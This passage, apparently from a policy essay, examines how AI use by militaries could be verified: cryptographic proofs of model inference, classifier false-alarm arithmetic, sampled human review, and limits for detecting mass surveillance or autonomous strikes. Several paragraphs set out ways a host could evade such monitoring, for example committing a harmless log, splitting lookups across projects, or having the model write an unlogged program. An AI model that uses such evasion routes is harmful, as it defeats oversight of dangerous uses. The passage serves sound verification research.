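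Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work. The host first rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. It locks the weights and intermediate results into short fingerprints called commitments, which it can't change afterward. Most of a model's work consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the inspector test a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so about a billion terms take 30 rounds. In each round the inspector sends a random challenge, and the test would almost certainly catch a host that had lied about the sum. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the host proves that its values appear in a table prepared in advance.

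The inspector's part is quick, but the host must process every one of those terms, which made the proofs impractical for years. The 18-day estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite comes from multiplying the 803 seconds needed to prove one pass through the model by 2,000, as if each new token needed a separate proof. Xia and colleagues note that a single pass in that system covered 2,048 tokens, and that newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Proofs are even easier for a classifier, since it processes text that already exists.

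The computation needed to prove which model produced a reply has also fallen sharply. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a reply came from a model the company had committed to. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve handles 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times the normal computation.

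At that speed, proving a classifier's work on 10 million requests of 1,000 tokens each would occupy about 35 H100s for a month. This is expensive for an auditor but affordable for the Pentagon. A classifier much smaller than Maverick should need fewer chips. Longer requests would cost more. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, notes that FlashProve's result is for texts of 1,024 tokens. An analyst's request with 30 intelligence reports attached could be many times longer.

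*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that systems like FlashProve produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model, while the real model uses rounded decimals and sometimes gives a different answer. This is a serious problem for proving what ChatGPT told an officer, but much less of one for a classifier, because the two sides can agree to treat the whole-number version as the official one.

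Song's own prototype checks random pieces of the calculation the model actually ran. Under its default settings, a provider could do almost half the work wrongly and still pass, although stricter settings are available that take more resources. The prototype also doesn't verify what outside tools return, so an inspector couldn't use it to find out whether a targeting database was out of date.

Methods that need less computation prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds, but it mainly guarantees that the inspector can detect a model that behaves very differently from the agreed one. A host that altered the classifier to ignore a single code name might pass. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove a complete session with a coding assistant in about 100 seconds, and an inspector can check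 the proof in 0.28 seconds. Methods like theirs might eventually cover a model that searches databases and runs other programs, as models in Maven may do.

The host needs a copy of the classifier to produce any of these proofs, so the classifier can't be secret from the host. The proof also applies only to the log the host committed to. A log full of harmless requests would pass every mathematical test, like the matching but empty containers that worried the Sandia experts.

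### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a military network handles 10 million requests in a month, of which 1,000 break the rules. The classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

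The classifier flags about 100,900 requests, and fewer than 1% of them are real violations. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy about 53 people full-time for the month. These reviewers would all need clearances and would read nearly 100,000 secret requests that broke no rule, which no military would accept from a foreign inspector.

Releasing only the total doesn't solve the problem. With no violations, the same classifier would flag about 100,000 requests, so the 1,000 forbidden ones raise the total by less than 1%. A false-alarm rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would also add 1,000 flags. Nobody could measure the error rate on secret military requests that precisely, so an inspector who saw the total would learn almost nothing about whether a violation had occurred. A yes-or-no report on whether anything was flagged would be worse, since the answer would be "yes" every month.

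Reviewers can do better by reading a random sample of the flagged requests. A sample of 335 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 900 real violations, and one person could read it in about 28 hours. A random sample of the same size from the whole log would have only about a 3% chance of including a violation, so the classifier is useful even though nearly all its alarms are false. But sampling works only for widespread violations. If there were 10 forbidden requests instead of 1,000, a sample of 335 flagged requests would have about a 3% chance of including one.

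The two sides could also choose a classifier that flags fewer requests. Scher and Thiergart argue that it could miss many violations and still be useful, because a serious violation takes many requests and finding even one would have major consequences. A classifier that caught only 10% of forbidden requests, but wrongly flagged one permitted request in 100,000, would flag about 200 requests in the example, half of them forbidden. A small joint team could read them in a few days. It isn't known whether any classifier can be that precise on military text, where a lawful order to destroy a bridge and an unlawful one may differ by a single fact.

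A second AI system could check the first one's flags before any human saw them. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would leave about 810 real violations and 1,000 false alarms. The two systems would probably misread the same requests, so the improvement would be smaller. Scher and Thiergart propose using AI in this way, to examine sensitive data and release only a harmless conclusion, but warn that it would have to resist text written to manipulate it.

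The team that reads the remaining cases should agree beforehand on what to do if nobody can explain a strange request. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that the host pause some of its computers. For an American deployment, the team could include staff from the inspector general, the military and an independent auditor. If two rival countries checked each other this way, they would have to show each other some real secrets, even if only a few hundred a month.

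### Mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare

The calculation assumes that each request is either forbidden or permitted. That assumption is often wrong for the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, because a single request may not reveal its purpose.

For mass surveillance, a better test would count how many different people in the United States one project had asked about in a month. Like the plutonium ratio, this count is measurable, and a sealed program could report, without naming anyone, whether any project had exceeded an agreed limit. If the limit were 1,000, a project that looked up 40,000 people would exceed it. A personnel office that used the model to process 50,000 soldiers' leave requests would also exceed it, and a reviewer would have to clear the office.

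The host would also know the limit, a problem Glaser and colleagues warned about with warheads. It could stay under the limit by dividing the 40,000 people among 50 projects of 800 each. An analyst could also ask the model to write a program that matches phone locations to home addresses. The log would contain one ordinary coding request, and the program could then process every American's records on an ordinary computer without using the model again.

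Lethal autonomous warfare is harder still to check for, because whether a use counts depends on whether a person reviews the model's answer. It would help if the log recorded whether a person or another program sent each request. But an officer could carefully review the results of automated requests, or type every request by hand and approve every answer without reading it carefully.

A sealed program would also need to read the strike records. If Maven links its strike orders to the requests behind them, the program could measure how long each officer took to approve a target after the model's answer appeared. It might report that officers approved 1,400 of the month's 2,000 strikes within ten seconds. That figure would reveal no target or source, and it would give a legislator a good reason to ask who had checked those 1,400 strikes. It would not prove that they went unchecked, because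 the same officer or a colleague could have studied the target the week before.

No classifier can supply the link when it is missing, for example because an analyst passed on the model's answer in conversation. The commander who later approves the strike may not know that a model was involved.
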